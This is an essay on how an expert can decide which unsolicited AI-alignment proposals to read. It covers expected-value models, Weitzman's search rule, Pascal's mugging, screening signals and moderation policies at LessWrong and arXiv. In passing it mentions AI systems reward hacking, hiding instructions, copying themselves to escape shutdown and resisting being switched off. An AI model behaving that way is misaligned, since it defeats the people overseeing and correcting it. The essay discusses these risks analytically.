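An imperfect duty leaves the researcher to decide how much to read, and that depends largely on what she gets for her time. A rough model helps. If she measures everything in hours of her own work, then for each proposal:

*net value = base rate × chance of recognising a good idea × value of the idea − reading time*

The base rate is the share of proposals that contain something useful. Recognition is a separate term because an expert can read a good idea and miss it, especially if the author has invented their own vocabulary. All the inputs below are illustrative. A few real hit rates are available from prize contests, but nobody seems to have measured the rate for unsolicited proposals sent to experts.

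### Two hundred proposals a year

Suppose a researcher receives 200 proposals in a year and 2 of them (1%) contain a useful idea. Each useful idea is worth 200 hours of her own work, or about five weeks. She takes 3 hours to read a proposal in full, and she recognises a useful idea 70% of the time.

Reading everything takes 600 hours and gains her 280 (2 × 0.7 × 200), so she loses 320 hours, or 1.6 hours per proposal. If she can't choose which proposals to read, she breaks even only if at least about 2.1% of them are useful, which is the 3 hours each takes to read divided by the 140 hours she can expect to gain from a useful one.

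Now suppose she first spends 5 minutes on each text to decide whether to read it in full, and this screen passes 80% of the good texts and 10% of the bad ones. Screening takes about 17 hours and leaves about 21 texts, which take another 64 hours to read. She loses some good ideas, so the return falls to 224 hours, but that is about 143 hours more than she spends. With the screen, she breaks even at a base rate of only 0.35%.

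Language models make proposals easier to write, which could change two of the inputs. The number of proposals could rise to 2,000 while the number of useful ones stays at 2. Fluent prose could also make bad proposals harder to spot, so that 30% of them pass the screen.

| Proposals (2 useful) | Policy | Hours spent | Hours returned | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Read everything | 600 | 280 | −320 |
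| 200 | Screen, 10% of bad texts pass | 81 | 224 | +143 |
| 200 | Screen, 30% of bad texts pass | 200 | 224 | +24 |
| 2,000 | Read everything | 6,000 | 280 | −5,720 |
| 2,000 | Screen, 10% of bad texts pass | 771 | 224 | −547 |
| 2,000 | Screen, 30% of bad texts pass | 1,970 | 224 | −1,746 |

With 2,000 proposals, only 0.8% of the texts that pass the screen are useful, a smaller share than in the unscreened inbox when there were 200. Even if the check took no time, she would lose 380 hours on the full readings. She does better to read nothing unless she has a 5-minute check that passes fewer than 1% of the bad texts. The next section covers which signals could make a check that selective.

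The assumption that the 1,800 extra proposals contain nothing useful may be too pessimistic, since language models also help people with good ideas write them up. If 7 of the 2,000 texts were useful, the original screen would be just about worth doing.

The model also understates the value of reading because an expert who finds a fatal error on page 4 can stop there. If bad texts take her one hour on average rather than three, screening 200 proposals gains 183 hours, and screening 2,000 loses only 147. But these are averages, and the result in any one year depends a lot on luck. Even in the favourable case with 200 proposals, she would spend some 80 hours and miss both useful ideas about one year in five.

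GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) criticises people who choose charities by multiplying rough guesses. That criticism also applies to the 143 hours, which would be quite different if a useful idea were worth 100 hours or 1,000. The comparisons between rows are more reliable, because the inputs would have to be very different to make reading everything better than screening, or to make a tenfold rise in useless proposals harmless.

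### Weitzman's rule for costly search

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman solved a more general problem about when searching is worthwhile. He imagines Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, but she can keep only the best prize. She also has a fallback, which she gets if she opens nothing.

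Weitzman gives each box a reservation value (he calls it a reservation price). This is the size of the sure prize that would make Pandora indifferent between stopping with that prize and paying to open the box as well. If *x* is the unknown prize, *c* the cost of opening the box and *z* the reservation value, then, ignoring delays, *z* solves

*E[max(x − z, 0)] = c*

In words, the average amount by which the prize exceeds *z*, counting zero when it doesn't, equals the cost of looking. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. The rule is convenient because each box's reservation value depends only on that box, so Pandora doesn't have to plan through every possible sequence.

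A proposal is a simple kind of box. It contains either a prize of fixed size *R*, with probability *p*, or nothing. As long as opening it pays on average, Weitzman's formula reduces to

*z = R − c/p*

The term *c/p* is the expected reading time needed to find one success. Before the screen, the researcher's chance of finding and recognising a useful idea in a given proposal is 0.7%, so a success takes about 429 hours of reading and is worth only 200. The reservation value is therefore negative, though the short formula no longer gives the exact figure. She is better off with her fallback of reading nothing, so she opens none of the boxes.

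After the screen, about 7.5% of the remaining texts are useful, and her chance of success is 5.2%. One success now takes about 57 hours, so the reservation value is about 143 hours (it matches the net gain for the year only by coincidence). She should start reading unless she already has something better. If she has room for one new project this year and already has an idea worth 150 hours, she should leave the pile alone, though a colleague with no project should still open it. When 2,000 proposals arrive, a success takes about 540 hours even after the screen, and the pile is no longer worth reading.

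Weitzman's rule favors long shots more than one might expect. In his own example, a firm can develop either of two technologies, alpha and omega, and would only ever use one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is better on every ordinary measure, but the firm should try omega first. If omega succeeds, the search is over, whereas after a poor result from alpha the firm would want to try omega anyway.

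By the same logic, an expert might read a stranger's screened proposal before a colleague's solid draft. Suppose the draft also takes 3 hours to read and is certain to give her an idea worth 15 hours. Its expected gain is higher than the proposal's (12 hours against about 7.5), but its reservation value is much lower (12 against 143). If she can use only one idea, she should read the proposal first. This order saves her only about nine minutes on average, because the proposal turns out well enough to let her skip the draft only about one time in 19.

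That advantage disappears if she has only one free afternoon. Weitzman points out that his rule doesn't work when Pandora can open only some of the boxes, and in that case the colleague's draft is the better choice. The rule also assumes Pandora keeps only one prize, but *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) notes that in many searches every prize counts. An expert who can use several ideas should keep reading after her first success, as long as each text is worth more than the time it takes.

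Weitzman also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. This is clearly false of proposals, many of which probably share an idea or a mistake. He thinks it plausible that a box with a lot in common with others should be opened earlier, because of what it reveals about them, though he has no simple rule for this. This gives the researcher a reason to read one typical example of each kind of proposal before deciding what to do with the rest.

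### Do the stakes justify reading everything?

A proposal's author may object that five weeks of one expert's work is trivial compared with human extinction, so the expert should read everything, just in case.

If an expert already works on reducing the risk, the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether she should spend an hour on her own research or on reading proposals. Call the value of preventing the catastrophe *S*. An hour of research lowers the probability of catastrophe by some tiny amount *a*, and an hour of reading lowers it by some tiny amount *b*. The two hours are worth *a × S* and *b × S*, so *S* cancels when she compares them. If extinction were a thousand times worse, both hours would be worth a thousand times more, and she should still choose whichever lowers the probability further. The model can therefore measure everything in hours of her own work, without including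 the value of preventing extinction.

A better argument for the author is that a useful idea might be worth far more than 200 hours. If the expert gets 200 proposals a year and reads them all without screening, she breaks even when the average useful idea is worth 429 hours. If one useful proposal in 100 is worth 20,000 hours, about ten years' work, the average nearly doubles to 398 hours, and her loss from reading everything shrinks from 320 hours to 43. But she still loses about 325 hours if she screens 2,000 proposals. At two useful proposals a year, she would expect one that valuable to arrive only once every 50 years. She may also be less likely to recognise it than an ordinary good idea, since it would presumably look stranger.

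The cancellation depends on what she would otherwise have done with the hour. Some machine-learning research does nothing to reduce the risk, and some may increase it. She also gives up much less than in the model if she reads on a train when she is too tired for research.

For someone who works on something else, the stakes don't cancel out. Suppose a statistician who designs crop trials saves a thousandth of a life, on average, with each hour of work. Suppose also that an hour with a random proposal would reduce the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in a trillion. With these invented numbers, the hour with the proposal is worth 0.008 lives, eight times as much as an hour on the trials, so it seems she should switch to the proposals.

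But she could spend the hour on the same risk in other ways, such as reading a good survey of the arguments or checking a statistical claim that many of them rely on. If one of these lowers the probability of catastrophe ten times as much as reading the proposal would, it's ten times better, and the size of the catastrophe again doesn't affect the comparison. So high stakes can give an outsider a strong reason to examine the subject, but a much weaker reason to read any particular proposal about it.

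### Pascal's mugging

Some authors will make a bolder version of the argument. One might write, "You may think my proposal has only a one in a million chance of saving humanity, but with 8 billion lives at stake, reading it saves 8,000 lives on average." Saving 8,000 lives would easily justify three hours of reading, and the researcher could get 200 proposals a year that make this claim.

Philosophers call this sort of offer Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill so many simulated people that the number could not be written out in full. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But a few more symbols are enough to name a vastly larger number, so the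 stranger can raise the stakes much faster than the threat loses plausibility.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned this into a dialogue with more manageable numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected reward is therefore 100 happy days, and Pascal, who has promised always to maximise expected value, gives up the wallet.

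In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to the risk of extinction instead of magic. He tells a descendant of Pascal in a pub that a secret group is about to release a plague, and that the price of one more pint will keep the only vaccine laboratory running. The descendant thinks the story has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. But humanity's future might contain ten quadrillion lives, so buying the pint saves ten lives on average. The mugger then explains that every action has some tiny chance of causing or preventing extinction, including the choice of where to buy groceries. Anyone who accepts "any chance of saving humanity" as a sufficient reason to act will never be able to consider anything else.

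Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, but they agree much less on why. Several of the explanations are useful to an expert who is sent more than they can read.

**Other long shots.** Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, point out that the mugger draws attention to one remote possibility and hides others. Perhaps a second stranger will reward Pascal with just as many happy days *because* he refused. If Pascal has no reason to think one of these more likely than the other, they cancel out. Similarly, spending three hours on this proposal might save humanity, but so might the researcher spending them on a different proposal or her own work. Balfour's mugger answers that the chances are never *exactly* equal, and with stakes this high the smallest difference decides what Pascal should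 do. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal can't tell which possibility is more likely. They accept that small risks count when someone can tell, as with the slight harm from a car's emissions. That seems right, so the author needs to give some reason to think this proposal is more likely to help than the other 199.

**Discounting claims with nothing behind them.** GiveWell's post starts from restaurant reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a safer choice than one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews shouldn't move anyone far from what they would expect of an ordinary restaurant. GiveWell applies the same reasoning to claims about doing good. Suppose that experience suggests actions have an average value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone now claims a value of *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of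 *X*. Weighting each figure by how precise it is gives an adjusted value of

*X / (X² + 1)*

A claim of 1 adjusts to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Past a certain point, a larger claim makes the action less attractive. If good evidence reduces the error on a claim of 10 to only 1, the adjusted value is 5.

The exact formula assumes a bell curve, which treats enormous values as practically impossible from the start. Someone who thinks a few ideas are worth thousands of times more than the rest should discount less steeply. Even then, an author who wants more attention should improve the evidence, because claiming higher stakes achieves nothing on its own.

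**Penalising claims of unusual influence.** The economist Robin Hanson suggested that hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of a huge number of people, so the probability of being that person should shrink as the number grows. The claimed number then roughly cancels out of the calculation. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes an awkward result in which the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers and his target still refuses to pay, because no evidence could overcome such a low starting probability. Yudkowsky thinks Hanson's reasoning can avoid this if people let the mugger's importance rise with the strength of the evidence, whatever number of lives he mentions. He finds the resulting state of mind odd but has no better proposal.

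**Ignoring the outlandish.** *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, by Kaczmarek, argues that we may ignore an improbable outcome only if it would force us to throw out our best understanding of how the world works, as interdimensional magic would. Some philosophers would instead round every sufficiently small probability down to zero, but Kaczmarek objects that this rules out good bets. Suppose a warlord asks for some pocket change and in return will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. It almost certainly won't snow, but most of us would pay, and snow there wouldn't contradict anything we know about the world. Under this rule, a researcher can dismiss a proposal that depends on new laws of physics, but must estimate the value of one that reports an overlooked flaw in a common training method in the usual way.

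A minority would take many of these bets. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast benefit can be better than the certainty of a modest one. But even a researcher who accepts this view should look for the *best* long shot available, and an unread proposal from a stranger is very unlikely to be it.

None of this makes existential risk from AI a mugging. Yudkowsky complains that people now use the term for any request with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low, a complaint also found in the EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*. Carlsmith's 5% estimate may be wrong, but 5% isn't a tiny probability. Asking for three hours because 1% of such proposals contain something useful isn't a mugging either. A request becomes one when the author multiplies a made-up chance of saving the world by the world's population.

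### What other people gain from an answer

So far, the model includes only the researcher's own benefit from reading. Her answer may also help the author and, if she publishes it, anyone else wondering about the same text.

The author's share could be substantial. Suppose she counts an hour of an author's time as a tenth of an hour of her own. She lost 1.6 hours per text by reading all 200 proposals, so her replies would make up for the loss if they saved each author 16 hours on average, plus a little more to cover the time she spends writing them. That average is conceivable, since someone about to spend a year on a hopeless idea could save a thousand hours. But a reply saves time only if the author drops or repairs the idea after hearing what is wrong with it. If one author in 50 does so and saves 200 hours, the average is 4 hours, well short of the 16 needed.

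Publishing an answer multiplies the benefit by the number of people who use it. Suppose the researcher spends 20 hours reading and reviewing an influential book, and the review saves each of 2,000 readers an hour of trying to check the book themselves. If an hour of a reader's time is again worth a tenth of an hour of hers, the review is worth 200 of her hours, as much as a useful idea, even if the book teaches her nothing. It would break even with 200 readers. A public reply to the stranger's proposal might take only 5 hours, including the reading, but to break even it needs 50 readers who would otherwise have spent an hour on the proposal, and there may not be any.

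The case for a public answer depends mostly on how many people the text has reached, and hardly at all on how good the text is. The case weakens quickly if someone else has already published a competent answer, so a tenth competent review of the same book adds little. A careless review can also mislead 2,000 people as easily as a good one can help them.

Even an obscure proposal can justify a short public note if several experts have received it. Suppose a stranger emails a proposal to 40 professors, and 4 of them would each spend 3 hours reading it, for a total of 12 hours. If one of them reads it and spends an hour writing a note, and the other three see the note first and skip the proposal, the total falls to 4 hours.

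A note is worth still more if it deals with a mistake that many proposals share. An expert who publicly explains why a common type of scheme fails can send the same page to later authors, and some of them may find it before they write anything. A private email with the same explanation helps one person, and the next expert who sees the mistake has to write the explanation again.

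## How to choose what to read

With 2,000 proposals a year, the 5-minute check leaves the researcher 547 hours worse off. She can do much better by checking in stages. Suppose she looks at every proposal for one minute and gives the 5-minute check only to those that pass, and each stage passes 80% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones that reach it. She then spends about 114 hours, including the full readings, and gets back 179, a gain of about 65 hours.

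That gain depends on the two checks catching different faults. If 30% of the bad texts that pass the glance also pass the longer check, she loses about 55 hours. Extra checks also reject good texts. If 80% of good texts pass each of five independent checks, only about a third pass all five. So she should start with the quickest check and know what each one misses.

Mathematicians and physicists have received unsolicited claims of breakthroughs for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide, in ten minutes or less, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He worried about missing a new Ramanujan (the self-taught Indian genius who wrote to Cambridge mathematicians uninvited), but also about spending his life checking crackpots' proofs. The mathematical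 physicist John Baez had already written the Crackpot Index, a half-joking scoring system for revolutionary theories of physics. It gives authors points for words in capital letters and for new terms they don't define, and 40 points for comparing themselves to Galileo.

### From the cover email to the argument

Researchers can often see who recommends a proposal before they read it. A recommendation is useful if the person making it has read the text, knows the field and would be embarrassed to be wrong. Casual approval is very weak evidence. When readers asked Aaronson about a preprint on the graph isomorphism problem (deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels), three commenters told him the paper looked good. It contained a mistake, and the author retracted it.

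Something similar happened in 2017, when Norbert Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, announced a solution to P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. According to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*, a Stanford mathematician reacted positively. Then a forum user wrote to Alexander Razborov, whose work Blum's proof relied on, and Razborov reportedly found an error. Aaronson had offered to bet $200,000 that the proof wouldn't last, and Blum later withdrew it. One specialist in the method was a much better guide than general enthusiasm. But looking for someone who will vouch for a piece screens out writers without connections.

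Next, she can see whether the author states the claim early. LessWrong's moderators list an unclear opening among their standard reasons for rejecting a newcomer's post. They explain in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that the first couple of paragraphs should make the main point obvious and ideally hint at the best argument for it. Aaronson similarly advises people who email academics to write a couple of paragraphs with a link, ask one clear question, and explain why they are writing to this person in particular. She can also compare the first page with the last, because Aaronson distrusts papers that promise a proof in the abstract and conclude that the method "seems to work". Looking for an early claim penalises authors who have a real idea but can't yet state it briefly, which probably describes a lot of people with new ideas.

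Checking whether the author knows earlier work takes a little longer. Aaronson is suspicious of papers that cite nobody, never explain why previous attempts failed, or spend pages on definitions that every reader knows. An author who proposes a way to keep an AI system easy to switch off should at least mention instrumental convergence. The researcher can also look up two of the references, since an invented reference is among the few faults that justify stopping at once. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that arXiv, the largest server for papers posted before peer review, now treats invented references as grounds for a one-year ban.

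This check misses people who reach a good result without having read the field's literature. It also works badly in a field with hardly any literature, as Yudkowsky's was in 2001. And a long, accurate bibliography doesn't mean the author has added anything to the field.

An expert has to use her own expertise to find a checkable claim. "This method will align AI with human flourishing" is too vague to be wrong. "A network trained this way will admit to hidden instructions at least 90% of the time" can be tested, because it could turn out to be false. Even without an experiment, she can ask whether the same argument would also prove something known to be false. Aaronson's example involves 3SAT, a puzzle in which each condition links three true-or-false choices. Most experts think the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Some claimed proofs of this use an argument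 that would work equally well for 2SAT, where each condition links only two choices. But fast methods for 2SAT exist, so the argument must be wrong.

Experts can also test an alignment proposal by checking whether its reasoning implies something known to be false. Suppose an author argues that a system will be honest because its designers reward honest answers. If that reasoning were sound, reward hacking would never happen, but it happens regularly. An expert who notices this has refuted the argument without reading the rest of the proposal, although the proposal might still work for some reason the author hasn't noticed. Known impossibility results save even more time. Aaronson spent four months proving one and later used it to reject papers without reading them.

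A checkable claim can still be trivial. Aaronson's last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He calls this the hardest sign to apply but says it is often decisive. It would count against a plan to control a superintelligent system by adding a paragraph to its instructions. But experts disagree about how to apply it. One of Aaronson's commenters thought that a celebrated 2002 paper, which gave a fast and fairly elementary test for prime numbers, showed this sign and two others. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in the paper, and a reason nobody had thought of it before.

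Finally, the researcher can ask what would refute the proposal. Baez gives 50 points, the highest score in the Crackpot Index, for claiming a revolutionary theory without making any concrete, testable predictions. That standard is fair in physics, but applied strictly it would exclude much of the serious writing on existential risk, which concerns systems that nobody has built. For such texts it's better to look for a crux, a claim that would change someone's conclusion if it were settled. One crux is whether training tends to give systems goals that their designers didn't choose. An author who can say what would change their mind about that deserves more time than one who can't.

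### Is a doctorate a good signal?

Readers can check in seconds whether someone has a doctorate or a research record, which take years to acquire, and people who have one make fewer elementary mistakes in their own field. Aaronson accepts that a claim from Razborov deserves more attention than the same claim from a stranger. But he left authors' identities off his list because he saw the danger of elitism, and included only what a reader can infer from the text.

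Yudkowsky thinks experts often misreport how much credentials matter to them. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), he describes people who hear about superintelligence and reject it at once because it reminds them of science fiction or a doomsday cult. Asked why, they look for a respectable reason and settle on his lack of a PhD. If he got one, he thinks, they would tell him to come back with tenure at a major university. He suspects it would take about a Nobel Prize for credentials alone to overcome a stranger's first impression of a claim this odd.

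As evidence, Yudkowsky points out that people don't complain about his missing doctorate when he writes about human rationality. He also cites Eric Drexler, who predicted machines that build things atom by atom and was also told to get a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the technical details and earned a doctorate for it. As far as Yudkowsky heard, none of the people who had given Drexler that advice changed their minds.

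The point about rationality is weaker than it looks, because it's reasonable to want better credentials behind a surprising claim about technology than behind advice on clear thinking. The Drexler story is a single case, and some of his critics may have had technical objections that his doctorate didn't answer. At most, the essay shows that people misstate their reasons, so credentials may still be informative.

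A researcher who declines to read these 40 pages because the author has no research record can test whether that is her real reason by asking herself whether she would read them if a professor had sent them. If she still wouldn't, her reason is something else, perhaps that the scheme resembles twenty others that failed. She should give that reason or none at all, because an author who takes "come back when you have a PhD" literally could lose six years and still not be read.

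Experts who rely on credentials will trust some work that is wrong and miss some that is worth reading. Blum held a university chair and a serious mathematician wrote the graph isomorphism paper, but both were wrong, as Pauling was about vitamin C. A rule of reading only people with doctorates would have excluded everything Yudkowsky wrote.

Baez didn't follow such a rule. In 2011 he interviewed Yudkowsky in three instalments on his blog. This was consistent with his Crackpot Index, which gives no points for lacking a degree but gives 10 to authors who mention that they went to school, as if this were evidence of sanity. By 2011 Yudkowsky had also published several years of essays, from which a reader could learn far more about him than from a diploma. Most strangers have no such body of work, so for them a credential is still useful as a first guess, though a good first page should be enough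 to overturn it.

### What language models broke

Aaronson's first sign of a wrong mathematical breakthrough was that the authors didn't use TeX, the typesetting system that nearly all mathematicians use. In 2008 he estimated that this test caught at least 60% of them. It must catch very few now, because any chatbot will produce TeX on request.

The test worked because learning TeX took some effort, and most people outside the field never bothered. Length, fluency and technical vocabulary were similar signals, since writing 40 pages used to take weeks and using a field's terms correctly usually meant having read its papers. These signals showed that the author had put in time, though not that the idea was good. One LessWrong commenter calls writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", which a language model reduces or even destroys.

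A model can now write 40 fluent pages in a few minutes, whether or not the idea is good. Bad texts therefore show the old signs of quality, such as fluency and length, about as often as good ones do, so these signs no longer help readers choose. Length may even have become a bad sign in an unsolicited proposal, since the author can produce a long text with no effort and it still takes several hours to read.

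Readers can't reliably recognize AI-written text. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), the physics blogger Peter Woit writes that he finds it increasingly hard to tell AI comments from human ones, and that he won't delete comments just for being non-human. Readers can still use signals that are hard to fake or easy to check, such as a specialist who vouches for the text, references that exist and code that runs. Asking an author an unexpected question about the text used to be a good test too, but the author can now paste the question into a chatbot.

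### How LessWrong changed its screening

LessWrong screens a large amount of this kind of writing. Its moderators review every newcomer's first post. They used to either approve weak posts, which readers then voted down, or reject them privately. In 2023 they began publishing the posts they rejected, usually with a reason, such as beginner-level material on AI, ignorance of earlier discussion or muddled reasoning. Authors can message the moderators to contest a decision, and other users can argue about it in public. An outsider could also sample the rejected posts and count how many were rejected by mistake, which nobody can do with the emails an expert deletes.

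Text written by language models soon became a separate problem. The site's first rules on it, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), banned AI text from first posts. Established users could get help from a model if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and spent at least one minute per 50 words. At that rate, a 40-page proposal of 16,000 words would take more than five hours of the author's time, longer than the researcher would need to read it. In the comments, a moderator said that distinguishing AI submissions from human ones had become a lot harder in a month or two.

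The 2025 rules also told users to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this was in practice a ban on AI text, which they enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced these rules in March 2026. Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a marked block that names the model. Using a model for light editing or research is exempt. Software automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, now including those by established users.

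The moderators mainly argue that readers want to know what a person thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the answer shouldn't be that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't that confident. Experts have good reason to care too, because a reply is largely wasted on an author who doesn't hold the view it criticises.

Some careful users of AI models objected to the new rules. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini model turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He thought the rules would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as AI writing, and he expected readers to take that label as a warning that the posts were slop. He said he would have broken the rule or posted elsewhere. Another user was two-thirds of the way through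 a long series written in a similar way. Others defended the researcher Jan Kulveit, who writes some posts with a model, and one of them pointed out that good joint writing almost never divides neatly into human and AI parts.

The moderators replied that cleaning up dictation was fine and that Nanda's posts had scored zero on their detector. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written every word. A moderator rejected this because too many people, including well-regarded users, misjudge whether they stand by a text that much.

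Both sides have a point. Nanda's posts were worth reading, and a label that put readers off would have done harm. But the detector didn't flag them, so in his case it separated careful use of a model from careless use, even though the written rule didn't. A detector only measures style, though, not whether the author understands the argument, and a clumsy human writer with a good idea could fail it. In July 2026, the EA Forum, where many people who work on existential risk also post, chose labels for AI use.

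### How preprint servers responded

For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, refused new papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI unless a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted them. It made case-by-case exceptions for studies of AI's effects on society. The pause saved its volunteers time because they could recognise the topic at a glance, but it excluded good papers on AI risk along with bad ones.

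Under the policy that followed, according to SocArXiv's director, Cohen, moderators insist on judging papers themselves and refuse to defer to automated systems or join a technological arms race. LessWrong's approach is nearly the opposite. SocArXiv's is probably fairer to unusual papers, but it takes more of the volunteers' time, which was already scarce.

arXiv has mostly restricted who can submit and how often. In January 2026, as Gault (2026) reports, it stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient for new authors, who now need an endorsement from an existing one. Then on 1 October it limited each author to two new submissions per calendar month, with at most three active at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions had risen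 from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that last month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so the astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns uploading. In October, the first month under the limit, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month isn't enough to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it.

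The cap targets authors who submit many low-quality papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, described them as a fairly small share of authors. The cap may also improve what they send, because someone who can submit only two papers has a reason to pick the best two. It doesn't stop an unknown author from submitting a single bad paper.

The growth is also uneven across fields. The Insider reports that arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years. In Woit's part of theoretical physics, January submissions rose only from 544 to 617. Woit had thought that submissions nearly doubled in one year, until a commenter noticed that he was counting papers by the date of their latest revision. An expert in a field with slow growth may not need new screening rules yet, but anyone who receives alignment proposals probably does.

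### When AI-assisted work is right

Experts can't ignore everything written with AI, because much new mathematics now discloses AI help and some of it is correct. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report, describes people without advanced training who solve hard problems with AI and post the results on arXiv. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, a mathematician at the University of Arkansas, described a paper that correctly solved a long-standing problem but was so makeshift that it drew complaints. An expert who screened out papers that were by outsiders, written with AI or badly explained could have missed that solution.

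The complaints had some basis. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told RMF24 that mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, not just know that it is correct, and that AI is sometimes very bad at explaining this. He also said that nobody can now find the valuable papers among each day's new ones without AI tools, so mathematicians have to decide how far to trust AI systems as reviewers. But whether a model wrote a paper has become a poor guide to whether the paper is right, and in mathematics there is now a way to check that directly.

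An author can write the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, an expert only has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, which might take up two pages for a 200-page proof, and check that the author hasn't added any unproved assumptions.

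In 2008 Aaronson joked about people who thought checking proofs by computer would solve his problem. If everyone wore seat belts there would be fewer serious accidents, he said, but the patient was already bleeding in the emergency room. One of his commenters asked whether computer checking was a serious option for hard problems. It is now, partly because language models can do much of the tedious work of translating proofs into a form that software can check. Readers no longer have to trust an unknown author's algebra, though RMF24 notes that they still have to trust the software and the people who use it.

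This matters for existential risk because ordinary proofs contain mistakes. Gwern's *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* discusses how such mistakes limit what a proof can show about very small risks. Suppose an author proves that a design has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, but one such proof in 100 contains a fatal error, and the real risk is 5% when it does. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, roughly 500 times the author's figure, almost entirely because the proof might be wrong. A computer check could remove most of the errors in the mathematics.

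Checking a proof by computer can't remove errors in its assumptions, and most alignment proposals depend on assumptions. If a stranger's proposal contains a computer-checked proof that a system indifferent to being switched off will never resist it, a researcher can accept the theorem without reading the proof. She still has to ask whether any known training method produces a system that is indifferent in the author's sense, and whether the author's definition of "switched off" covers a system that has already copied itself to another computer.

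## Ignoring a text: what it saves and what it costs

However the researcher screens her inbox, most proposals will get no answer. If she gets 200 proposals a year and gives each a 5-minute check, there are about 179 that she never reads in full. Compared with reading everything, this saves her about 519 hours, and she misses ideas worth 56 hours. That's an excellent trade for her, but the calculation leaves out the effects on the writers, who hear nothing, and on the field, which may end up with hardly any outside critics if most experts do the same.

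Besides saving time, experts may stay silent to avoid lending a claim credibility. Levy's argument about speaking invitations supports this concern for public exchanges, but hardly at all for private reading. Some people also think that the whole subject of extinction draws effort away from harms that AI is already causing.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three Montreal academics and a Google vice president in all, make this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. They accept that a superintelligent system could cause extinction but think it very unlikely, partly because AI depends on people. Before a system could do without us, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people could intervene at each step.

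Governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can't study every risk at once. Rules aimed at preventing extinction may also hinder other goals. For example, restricting the open release of AI models makes sense as a defence against rogue systems, but it could make the industry less transparent and help monopolies. Richards and colleagues therefore argue that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, such as surveillance and biased decisions, but that prioritising those harms doesn't weaken protection against extinction.

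In *AI and the falling sky*, a paper in a medical ethics journal, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) also worry that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate about the ethics of AI, because their companies profit from it. They say headlines about extinction distract from other problems, such as one in a preliminary medical study, where the language model GPT-4 recommended different treatment depending on a patient's race or gender. They also think nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's existence, so it would be inconsistent to halt AI for that reason while doing little about the others.

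Richards and colleagues want research on existential risk to continue and object only to making it a global priority, while Jecker and colleagues want people to take it seriously alongside other concerns. An expert who uses the present-harms objection to justify never looking into existential risk goes further than either group does.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that nobody can settle by reasoning alone whether discussing extinction draws attention away from bias. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, more for extinction means less for bias. But stories about extinction could also get people interested in AI's effects generally, and some of that interest could go to bias.

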